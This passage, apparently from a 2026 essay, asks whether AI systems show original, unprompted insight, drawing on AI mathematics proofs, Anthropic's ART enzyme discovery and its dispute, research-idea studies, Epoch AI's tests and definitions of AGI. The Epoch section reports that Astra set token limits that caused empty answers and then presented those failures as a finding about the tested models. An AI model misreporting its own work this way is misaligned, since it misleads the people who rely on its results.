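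The proof is correct. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the Lean community certified it within a day. Pagel says no human has read all of it, and reports Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

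A sceptic could take this as a distinction between proof and insight, and it is true that mathematicians have the machine's proof but don't yet understand it. That doesn't mean the proof lacks a new idea, since Alpöge identifies one in the letter. Mathematicians also understand other AI proofs better. The nine mathematicians' version of the unit distance proof takes a few pages, and Shankar finds it a very "human" argument. In October, experts also made sense of an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

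In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. He also predicted that there would soon be results people couldn't dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss that way. Wood's warning about the unit distance result still applies to all of these successes. They don't show how many times a model's announced proof was wrong, so they establish that models can have important new ideas, but not how reliably.

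### Sutton's argument about imitation

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, thinks that ordinary generative AI can't make discoveries. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he gave the argument. It can be set out like this:

1. Discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. Somebody or something has to produce different ideas, test them, and keep the ones that work.
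2. A model that learns only to resemble examples, as in supervised learning, is good to the extent that its output is like the examples.
3. Where its output departs from them, nothing it has learned distinguishes a brilliant departure from a mistake.
4. So it may produce a good new idea, but it can't recognise the idea as good, and the idea is lost.

Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good.

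The third step is the weakest, because a model can also learn judgement from examples. Its training text includes millions of reviews, corrections and refutations, and by learning to predict them it may have learned something about why ideas fail. Whether it has learned enough is an empirical question, and people who built daydreaming loops mostly found that it hadn't.

The results of 2026 don't refute Sutton, because he exempts systems that evaluate their own output. He credits several of them with true creativity, including AlphaGo, the Go program that played a famously strange 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol. The run that raised the figure for Riemann's zeros closely followed his three stages. It generated ideas, 650 of which failed, tested them with referees and numerical checks, and recorded what survived in a paper. The unit distance model had no outside checker,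 but it still recognised a promising idea. Shankar, who read its reasoning, says it moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked on that one methodically.

So the argument still holds, but it applies to fewer and fewer of the systems people use. It doesn't apply to a reasoning model whose training rewarded correct solutions. It is also unrelated to prompting, because a system could go through all of Sutton's stages while answering one question.

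It does leave a serious doubt about fields where, unlike in mathematics, software can't check the answers. Goedecke raises a related worry about systems that pair a generator with a checker. A random number generator connected to a test for primes will find primes, but nobody would call the generator clever. Tao's calculation is a good reason to think the Jacobian counterexample wasn't found that way. In a field without a reliable checker, there would be no reliable way to pick out even the lucky guesses.

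### The missing spark

Goertzel complained to Musser in September that Astra only speeds up what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. This complaint is harder to make precise. The best reason to take it seriously is that Goertzel was describing daily work. A system might solve a famous problem after 60 copies work on it for a day and a half, yet never say anything in an ordinary research conversation that makes the other person stop and think. Many good human colleagues say such things regularly, and none of the proofs shows that a model does.

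As a claim about AI in general, though, it was doubtful even at the time. Scores of excellent mathematicians had tried the unit distance problem without solving it before a model did in May. By November, Alpöge was saying the opposite of what Goertzel had said, and he was talking about his own speciality. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37.

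Goertzel's remark may still hold, but only about one model and one user. Astra isn't the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's unit distance model was internal. Goertzel would have to define a spark before evidence could settle the claim. For example, researchers could write down what they expect to try next, look at a model's suggestions, and count how often a suggestion that wasn't on their list turns out to be worth pursuing.

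The philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) raises a different reservation in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*. She contrasts a "checklist model" of progress, in which mathematics advances by settling problems that people have listed as important, with an open-ended model, in which part of the work is deciding what mathematics is for. Nearly all the famous results of 2026 fit the checklist model. More results like them could appear for years without addressing her reservation, which concerns the choice of problems more than the originality of the solutions.

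### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that goes beyond known problems. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

This test is attractive because the system couldn't have memorised the answer and the judges would already know what a correct answer looks like. It would also test Boden's third kind of creativity. Anyone who proves the Riemann hypothesis works within rules that everyone accepts, and those rules determine what counts as success. Einstein had to give up the assumption that gravity is a force acting across flat space, and when he started, there was no accepted standard by which he could know that this was the right assumption to drop. No mathematical proof shows that a machine can do that, so the results of 2026 don't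 answer the sceptics on this point.

Either result of the test could be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to learn from. A pass would be suspect if the training data included anything later, such as a modern preface to an old book or a journal catalogued under the wrong date.

The cutoff year also matters a great deal. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as a geometry of space and time. Einstein had also proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and had predicted from this that the sun bends starlight, though his figure was half the correct amount. A system with a 1911 cutoff would therefore start with many of Einstein's own insights, while one with a 1904 cutoff would have almost none of them.

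Much of the rest of general relativity was also a recombination of existing ideas. The mathematics of curved spaces had existed since Bernhard Riemann's work in the 1850s, and Einstein learned it from his friend Marcel Grossmann in 1912. Anyone who dismisses the unit distance proof because its ingredients were already in the literature would have to explain why general relativity is different. The difference is probably one of degree, since on Gowers's measure a physicist in 1911 would surely have needed a longer series of hints to reach Einstein's equations than the unit distance proof required.

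The wording of the question would provide some of those hints. Asking the system to "find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" would give it a problem that several physicists were already working on, while asking "Is anything wrong with physics?" would leave it to find the problem as well. Its answer could be checked against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's equations give that number without any adjustment, and the system's equations should too.

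Even the vaguer question is a request, so a system that passed would have shown that it can be original when asked, but not that it can be original unprompted. A system that failed might still have human-level intelligence, because nearly all physicists alive in 1911 had the same information as Einstein and didn't find general relativity either.

New physics would avoid the trouble with old texts. Pagel reports that on 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity after months of close work with Astra. Physicists have looked for such a theory for about a century, so the answer could not have been in the training data. But there is also no known answer to check the theory against, and a person was involved at every stage. To find out how much of the idea was Astra's, someone would have to go through months of conversation and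 note who suggested what.

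## Choosing the question

Physicists wanted a quantum theory of gravity long before Astra helped propose one, and people had also posed nearly all the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. A supporter of the insight requirement can accept that the solutions were original and still object that a human-level mind finds worthwhile questions as well as answers. This is the strongest version of the requirement. A timer can start an AI working without a prompt, and a loop can pick topics at random, but neither method identifies which of many possible questions deserves a year of work.

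Solving a hard problem already involves posing smaller ones. A stronger requirement for general intelligence would be the ability to pose questions worth asking even if they don't help with anyone's request.

### Galileo's lanterns

In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution". They thought solving a problem may take only mathematical or experimental skill, while raising a new question takes creative imagination.

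Many scholars of Galileo's time, including Descartes, believed that light travels instantly, so they saw nothing to measure. Galileo proposed an experiment in which two people stand far apart at night with covered lanterns. One uncovers a lantern, the other does the same on seeing the light, and the first person notes the delay. Over a mile, light takes about ten millionths of a second to go there and back, some 1/20,000 of a person's reaction time, so the method could not work. But the question was a good one, and in 1676 Ole Rømer found evidence of the delay in the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons.

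With the word "often", Einstein and Infeld allow for exceptions such as Fermat's last theorem, which takes one line to state and took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Their claim is also the opinion of two physicists looking back at the history of their subject. Psychologists later tried to measure whether people who are better at finding problems produce better work.

### Thirty-one art students

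Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems, which reach the solver already formulated, from discovered problems, which the solver has to formulate. Exam questions are usually presented problems, while an artist facing a blank canvas has to discover a problem to work on.

In the 1960s, researchers watched 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago draw a still life. Each student came into a room with two tables. One held 27 objects, including a velvet hat and a brass horn, and the other was empty. The student chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them.

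The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. They also noted whether he settled on a composition early or kept changing it. Some students picked a few objects within minutes and spent the rest of the session drawing. Others handled many objects and were still changing the arrangement well into the drawing. Artists and critics then rated the drawings.

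Students who explored more before they began tended to make drawings that the judges found more original. The correlation was a little over 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exploration was less strongly correlated with craftsmanship, which fits the idea that finding a problem and executing a solution are partly separate skills. About seven years later, roughly half the students had given up fine art. The students who had explored more tended to be more successful as artists, with a correlation of about 0.3.

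That is a remarkable result for about an hour of drawing, but the study had only 31 people. In a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, and a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with no relationship. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between problem finding and creativity. Exploring more also may not have caused the students' success, since those who cared more about art may have both explored more and stayed in the profession longer.

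The study also tested a narrower ability than its fame suggests. The researchers asked every student to draw a still life, so the experiment measured how people choose a problem within an assignment. Someone could give a machine the same kind of test. The experiment can't show whether the students who explored most also started more unassigned projects.

### Deutsch's test

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim. He thinks a general intelligence must be able to choose its own problems, even against the wishes of whoever built it. His reasons, set out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and later essays, come from Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows:

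1. People create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them.
2. The guessing starts from a problem, which is a conflict between ideas.
3. A general intelligence can create explanations about anything, including what is worth doing.
4. So it can criticise any problem that others set it, and replace it with a better one.
5. A program that can only pursue an objective fixed by other people is therefore not a general intelligence, however well it performs.

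The argument shows less than it seems to, because its fourth step is about what a system *can* do. An employee who could refuse a pointless assignment, but has only been given sensible ones, is no less intelligent for never having refused. A machine could also show this ability in an answer. If someone asks for a cheaper way to heat a warehouse and the machine replies that it doesn't need heating because the goods keep better in the cold, the machine has criticised the problem without initiating anything.

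In September 2025 Deutsch discussed the matter by video with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at an award ceremony for Altman in Berlin. Deutsch said he had not expected that something could hold an open-ended conversation without being an AGI, as language models do. He thought they lacked the kind of history we have for Einstein, who had a particular problem and reasons for caring about it. Altman asked whether it would convince him if a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could explain which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them. Deutsch agreed that it would, and Altman accepted this as the test.

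The test has two parts, choosing a question and solving it, and the solution is easier to check. A model could give a convincing account afterward of why it chose the question, because its training text includes many scientists' memoirs. A record made at the time would be much better evidence, and agents usually leave one.

Quantum gravity is also an odd example. It is one of the best-known open problems in physics, so a model that chose to work on it would have shown little skill in finding problems. The candidate theory of November 2026 is even further from passing, since Chandrasekaran worked on it with Astra throughout. A better example would be a machine that raised a question few people had thought to ask and left a record of how it arrived at that question. Anthropic announced something close to that in September 2026.

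### The enzyme search

Cells normally make RNA from DNA, and an enzyme called a reverse transcriptase does the opposite, making DNA from RNA. Many bacteria fight off viruses with the help of such enzymes. Biologists look for new ones partly because bacterial defences have become useful tools before, most famously CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. In CRISPR systems, bacterial DNA contains an array of repeated sequences separated by other DNA. The cell uses this array to make guides for its cutting enzymes.

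In September 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a new system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which the company named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat.

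*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave Claude one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, they recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

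ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

The technical report describes a later phase too, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes. In that phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Together, these accounts divide the choices like this:

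| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Look for new reverse transcriptase systems | People |
| Use this database | People |
| Which tasks to run, and when to add more | Agents |
| Read the raw DNA beside one unusual enzyme | An agent |
| Treat the repeats as worth a report | An agent, with another reviewing |
| What to analyse once the reports were in | People |

People therefore chose the field and the kind of object to look for, as the Paris Academy did for Poincaré, but an agent chose the more specific question of what these repeats were doing next to this enzyme. Nobody had asked for this observation or mentioned repeats, so it arguably counts as unprompted.

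The discovery of CRISPR itself began in much the same way. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were sequencing a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they came across strange repeats beside it. They reported the repeats and said nobody knew their function. Other researchers took about twenty years to show that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Biologists don't think less of the observation for having come up during other work.

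Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the ART array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus, so ART is still where Ishino's repeats were when they were first reported. Even if the system turns out to do nothing interesting, the agent's question was reasonable.

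### How much people guided the search

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and the team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. They had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

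Mestre worried that later models had been trained on this material, but he didn't allege deliberate copying. In Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called the result "essentially the same finding" and thought the more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. These replies address copying but not guidance. On guidance, the company says its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". That fits the 21.5 hours but not the later phase, when people directed the analysis. Dario Amodei was more careful, writing that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

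Even if nobody intervened during the search, people could still have guided the outcome before and after it. A biologist who names a family of enzymes in the brief because they suspect it is promising has already done some of the choosing. After the search, people received 19 reports, and the company announced one system. If the other 18 reports were mostly worthless, people did much of the judging that a scientist does when choosing a problem. Outsiders could assess both possibilities by reading the exact brief and the other reports.

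If Mestre's team knew about the repeats first, the finding wasn't historically original, but Claude might still have noticed them independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems". Finding something that several experts consider worth years of study is decent evidence of good taste in problems, provided the model hadn't already learned of their interest.

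A model had much less to choose in a project from the month before, described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). People picked the target proteins and gave Claude a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens on how to design small proteins that stick to them. Claude chose where on each target to attach a design and which software to use, and worked without further scientific guidance. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs and confirmed 354, covering 14 of the 15 targets. This success is much more firmly established than ART's importance, partly because the people who set the problem had also decided what would count as solving it.

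### Rating research ideas

One search can't show how good models are at choosing questions in general. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford ran the first large comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, each to write one idea on one of seven topics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model edited all the ideas into a similar style, so that reviewers couldn't easily tell from the prose whether a person or the program had written them.

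Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale for novelty, they gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 and the AI ideas an average of 5.64. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to be sure.

There were reasons for caution even when this result was widely reported as showing that AI had better research ideas than scientists. Most of the human authors came up with their idea just for the study and didn't consider it among their best. The program generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, but only around 200 were distinct. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. When the researchers used the judgments of half the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would rank high or low, they were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

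The 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. The researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours on theirs and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas now scored higher on several measures.

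Reviewers of a finished project can see problems that are hard to spot in an attractive proposal, such as a baseline method that does equally well or an experiment that can't distinguish between two explanations. Choosing a good question partly means foreseeing these problems. The 2024 models were apparently worse at this than at writing something that sounded new, and the reviewers of the proposals didn't foresee these problems very well either.

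Some of the novelty may not have been real. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. A reviewer who doesn't know the source would score such an idea as original.

All of this evidence comes from older models, and the ideas were about methods within a topic that people had supplied. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments to know whether the gap persists.

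### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

The most relevant recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. The models were generally better at clearly defined tasks than at tasks requiring judgement.

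During a pilot experiment, Astra limited tokens so tightly that the models it was testing returned no answer in 22% of runs. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A good researcher who saw so many empty answers would ask whether something was wrong with the setup. Astra was already running the experiment and didn't need to be asked for more initiative, but it failed to notice this question.

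Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also ranked their own output above better human work, which is a bad sign for any system that uses a model as its own critic.

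Epoch's staff are a small and unusual group, and they were judging whether machines could replace them. A low score might partly reflect their house style, particularly for graphics, but style doesn't explain misreading a pilot. Waiting for instructions can't easily explain the models' weakness either, since Epoch had assigned them every task.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes a similar pattern after he stopped assigning Claude the problems he would have chosen and let it look for problems that suited its abilities. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields.

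These are the links between distant fields that Patel had expected from a machine with so much in memory. At first, however, they were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields. Claude may have lacked the skill to recognise an important question, or it may not have known what ecologists wanted to find out, much of which they never write down.

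### Whether mathematics can choose its own questions

Mathematicians have had to think about this distinction more than most people, because machines can now do much of their other work. When the mathematician Ken Ono told students at Berkeley in September that their future profession might not exist, the audience reacted with anger and frustration, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). A common response is that proving theorems was never the most important part of the job.

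In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the theorem he considers his second best. It was easy to prove and, once he had the right setting, easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. Yet he thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved the conjecture.

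Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, compares AI to a high-speed train, which carries people further but doesn't choose the destination. When judging a mathematician's paper, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. This is a reasonable way to credit people, but it can't show that machines can't choose problems. If they learned to choose problems well, Guo would have to subtract that too. Guo also cites low scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that models lack broad understanding, but Astra surpassed those scores a week later.

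Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes an argument that wouldn't depend on how good the machines became. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, published on 4 December, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Logic treats all true theorems alike, and most have no direct practical use.
2. So a theorem's importance comes from the value that people assign to it.
3. While proofs were hard to find, mathematicians could let difficulty do much of the valuing for them.
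4. Machines have made proofs cheap, so mathematicians now have to decide openly what is worth doing.
5. AI can help them explore and evaluate the options, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

Outsiders sometimes accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts when they stop valuing whatever AI has learned to do. Braverman answers that changing what they value is part of their job. If somebody discovered how to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price the same day.

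The second step doesn't quite follow. Mathematicians often value a theorem because it explains or simplifies others, and whether it does so doesn't depend on what they think. Bessis's definitions helped settle a conjecture that people already cared about, and would have helped even if nobody had admired them. Still, any such chain of reasons has to end in something that people care about for its own sake, so a weaker form of Braverman's point holds.

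### Intelligence or interests?

Braverman's argument is about who has the right to decide what matters, and it gives no reason to think a machine is less intelligent than a mathematician. One mathematician can't decide what matters to another either, and a brilliant visitor from another planet would have no authority over what people on Earth find beautiful. Braverman himself says he isn't describing a contest to stay ahead of AI, "even when it comes to proposing good questions".

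A simple calculation helps to separate the two abilities involved in choosing a question. Suppose someone can spend a year on either question A, which has a 50% chance of yielding an answer, or question B, which has a 5% chance. The expected value of working on a question is *p* × *v*, where *p* is the chance of success and *v* is how much the answer is worth to the person. If the two answers are worth the same, A has ten times the expected value of B. If the answer to B is worth twenty times as much, B is the better choice, because 0.05 × 20 is 1 and 0.5 × 1 is 0.5.

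Two people could agree on both probabilities and still choose different questions without either being mistaken. Estimating *p* takes knowledge and judgement, and so does working out what else an answer would explain, which is part of *v*. But the rest of *v* depends on what a person cares about, and caring more about prime numbers than about beetles doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

So a good choice of problem impresses us mostly for the skill it takes, and a machine could show that skill on request. Someone could ask it which neglected question in a field deserves a year's work, then check whether the work produced valuable results. Epoch's results suggest that current models are still weak at this. That counts against their having human-level general intelligence, but it is consistent with the claim that competent answers are sufficient, because picking worthwhile problems is one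 more cognitive task that a system can do well or badly.

Interests of one's own can't appear in an answer. Deutsch could reply that without them there are no problems, because a conflict between two theories is a problem only for someone who minds it. But noticing a conflict doesn't require minding it. An oracle could list every place where two theories of gravity disagree, and identify which disagreement would be cheapest to test, while being indifferent to the result.

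A more practical reply is that interests improve skill. Someone who has cared about a question for ten years sees connections to it on cliff walks and in other people's lectures. A model that begins each job afresh has no such history, and an instruction to "find something interesting" can't replace it. A long-running agent that keeps good records might get some of the same benefit from a standing goal, even one a person gave it.

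Schwartz's experience suggests a way to test how much of the present weakness comes from not knowing what people care about. Ecologists could write down in detail what makes a question matter to them and which recent results disappointed them. One copy of a model would propose ecological questions after reading that document, and another would do so without it. Specialists would judge both sets blind, alongside questions from their colleagues. The judges would also need to see the work carried out, as the follow-up by Si and colleagues showed. If the copy with the document did as well as the colleagues and the other copy didn't, the model already had the skill and lacked only information about human interests. If both did badly, the model would still have to learn how to tell a good question from one that merely looks good.

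## Insight in every field as a yardstick

The strong form of the insight requirement demands original, unprompted insights in every field. A machine that learned to find good questions only in ecology would fail it. No person has ever met this requirement either, so using it as a standard for human-level intelligence needs justification, even though the word "general" makes it sound natural.

### How unevenly people produce original work

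In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, counted how many papers each chemist had in a journal index covering ten years, and how many entries each physicist had in a chronology of important discoveries. In both lists, nearly 60% of the people appeared only once. The number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 people with one contribution, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

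This pattern, Lotka's law, covers only people who have contributed at least once, which excludes nearly everyone. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes a similar imbalance across the sciences and the arts. In a typical field, the most productive tenth of contributors produce about half of the work, while the less productive half produce about 15%. Simonton also argues for an "equal-odds rule", by which a person's successes rise in proportion to their attempts, so people who produce many famous works tend to produce many forgotten ones too.

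These figures are for single fields, and they include work that somebody requested. Insights in several fields are even rarer. Thomas Young gave strong evidence that light behaves like a wave, explained how the eye changes focus and worked out part of the Egyptian hieroglyphic script. He is famous partly because so few people have contributed to so many fields, yet even he did nothing memorable in most of them.

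A calculation with assumed odds shows how strict it is to require insight in every field. Suppose one person in a thousand has an important unprompted insight in any given field, and there are only ten fields. If the fields are independent, the chance that one person has such an insight in all ten is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or one in 10³⁰, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

The fields aren't independent, because talent, education and free time help in all of them. Suppose instead that anyone who succeeds in one field has a one in ten chance in each of the others. The odds of succeeding in all ten improve to one in 10¹², but it's still unlikely that anyone in history has done it. If the chance were one in three, about 400 people alive today would have succeeded in all ten. Nobody can name one of them, so one in three is probably much too high.

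A supporter could weaken the standard by counting small insights that are new only to the person who has them. If 90% of people have such an insight in any given field, 35% have one in all ten, again assuming independence. But universities teach many more than ten subjects, and with 50 fields the share falls to about 0.5%.

A better way to fix the idea is to replace "every" with "any". Nobody has time for many careers, but a person who became a chemist might have become a good historian instead. A general intelligence would then only need to be *able* to have unprompted insights in whichever field it takes up, which is much closer to what people usually mean when they call the human mind general. This ability is hard to test in people because they can't start their lives again in another subject. Testing a machine is easy because researchers can start identical copies of it in different fields.

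### Humanity as the standard

Some people would keep the strong form but compare the machine with humanity as a whole, which does have original insights in every field. One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks someone could reasonably set the bar at "peak human intelligence". Another rejects the argument that a machine needn't match number theorists at number theory because no single person masters every discipline. AI has data, memory and energy that no person has, and the commenter would expect a human with the same resources to do at least as well. The commenter likens ignoring that advantage to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

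No single mind could meet a standard set by humanity as a whole or by the best person in each field, since the best number theorist and the best historian are different people. If critics can combine many people's abilities to set the standard, defenders can treat several machines as a group when trying to meet it, and the discoveries of 2026 did come from several different systems. In its assessment of Astra, the AGI Society objects to grouping systems this way because no single system has all the abilities spread across the group. Even as a group, the systems would fall short of insight in every field, because nearly all of their famous results are in mathematics.

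If a person who remembered everything in a good library would make discoveries constantly, and a machine with that memory makes few, the machine probably lacks some other ability that people have. Patel raised this point in a question to Amodei in 2023. But it doesn't follow that human-level intelligence requires constant discoveries. A person with a perfect memory and average insight would still have human-level intelligence.

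The same commenter suggests comparing the machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. The result depends on whether one counts the human's energy or pay. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that the electricity to run a human brain through one of its puzzle games would cost about 0.067 cents. Astra's cheapest run through the test set cost $17,332. Even if that were spread over a thousand games, it would be about 26,000 times as much per game. But the difference is far smaller when measured against what ARC Prize paid its human players, which was about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Neither comparison is much evidence of whether the machine can have an insight.

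### Three tiers of evidence

In their *Nature* essay, Chen and colleagues argue that people who demand great discoveries are asking for the wrong thing. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three increasingly demanding tiers, which Johnson summarises:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
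- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve.

The authors thought in February 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was enough for general intelligence. Chen told Johnson that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". According to Daily Nous, the authors also wrote in the essay that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than the models already provide.

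That is a good objection to the strong form, since anyone who made unrequested breakthroughs in every field would be far above the human level, but it doesn't work against the ordinary insight requirement. A nurse who notices that three patients with the same rash all had the same brand of dressing has had an unrequested insight, and no one would call the nurse superintelligent. The three tiers, as Johnson describes them, don't address initiative. A critic could add modest unrequested insights to the expert tier without requiring anything superhuman.

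Since February, the tiers have also come to look less like a ladder. AI has now produced third-tier results in mathematics, yet in November none of the models Epoch AI tested met its employee standard on any task. So a system can be superhuman in one field and below expert level in another. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* describes an article in *Science* in which Umang Bhatt and colleagues reject the idea of a single ladder towards human-level or superhuman intelligence. They would ask instead whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Under that approach, a company that wanted an analyst could ignore initiative, but a laboratory that wanted an independent researcher would have to test for it.

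### What definitions of AGI require

The word "autonomous" is the closest OpenAI's charter comes to mentioning initiative, but its standard is paid work. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets even the charter's paid-work standard.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a more detailed scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system by how it compares with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A "competent" system performs at least as well as half of those adults, a "virtuoso" system does better than 99%, and a "superhuman" one does better than all of them. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that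 a person fully controls to an independent agent, because they regard it as a choice about how people use a system. A machine could therefore reach a high level of AGI while remaining a tool.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence tests. The list has ten parts, each worth 10% of the score, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Testers set every task, and the closest ability to originality on the list is fluency, such as how many uses for an object someone can think of when asked.

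Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) requires much more initiative of AGI. He describes it as an "artificial scientist" that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. He thinks this takes autonomy, motives, an ability to learn about cause and effect, and a balance between exploring and using what it already knows.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, gives a fifth definition in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

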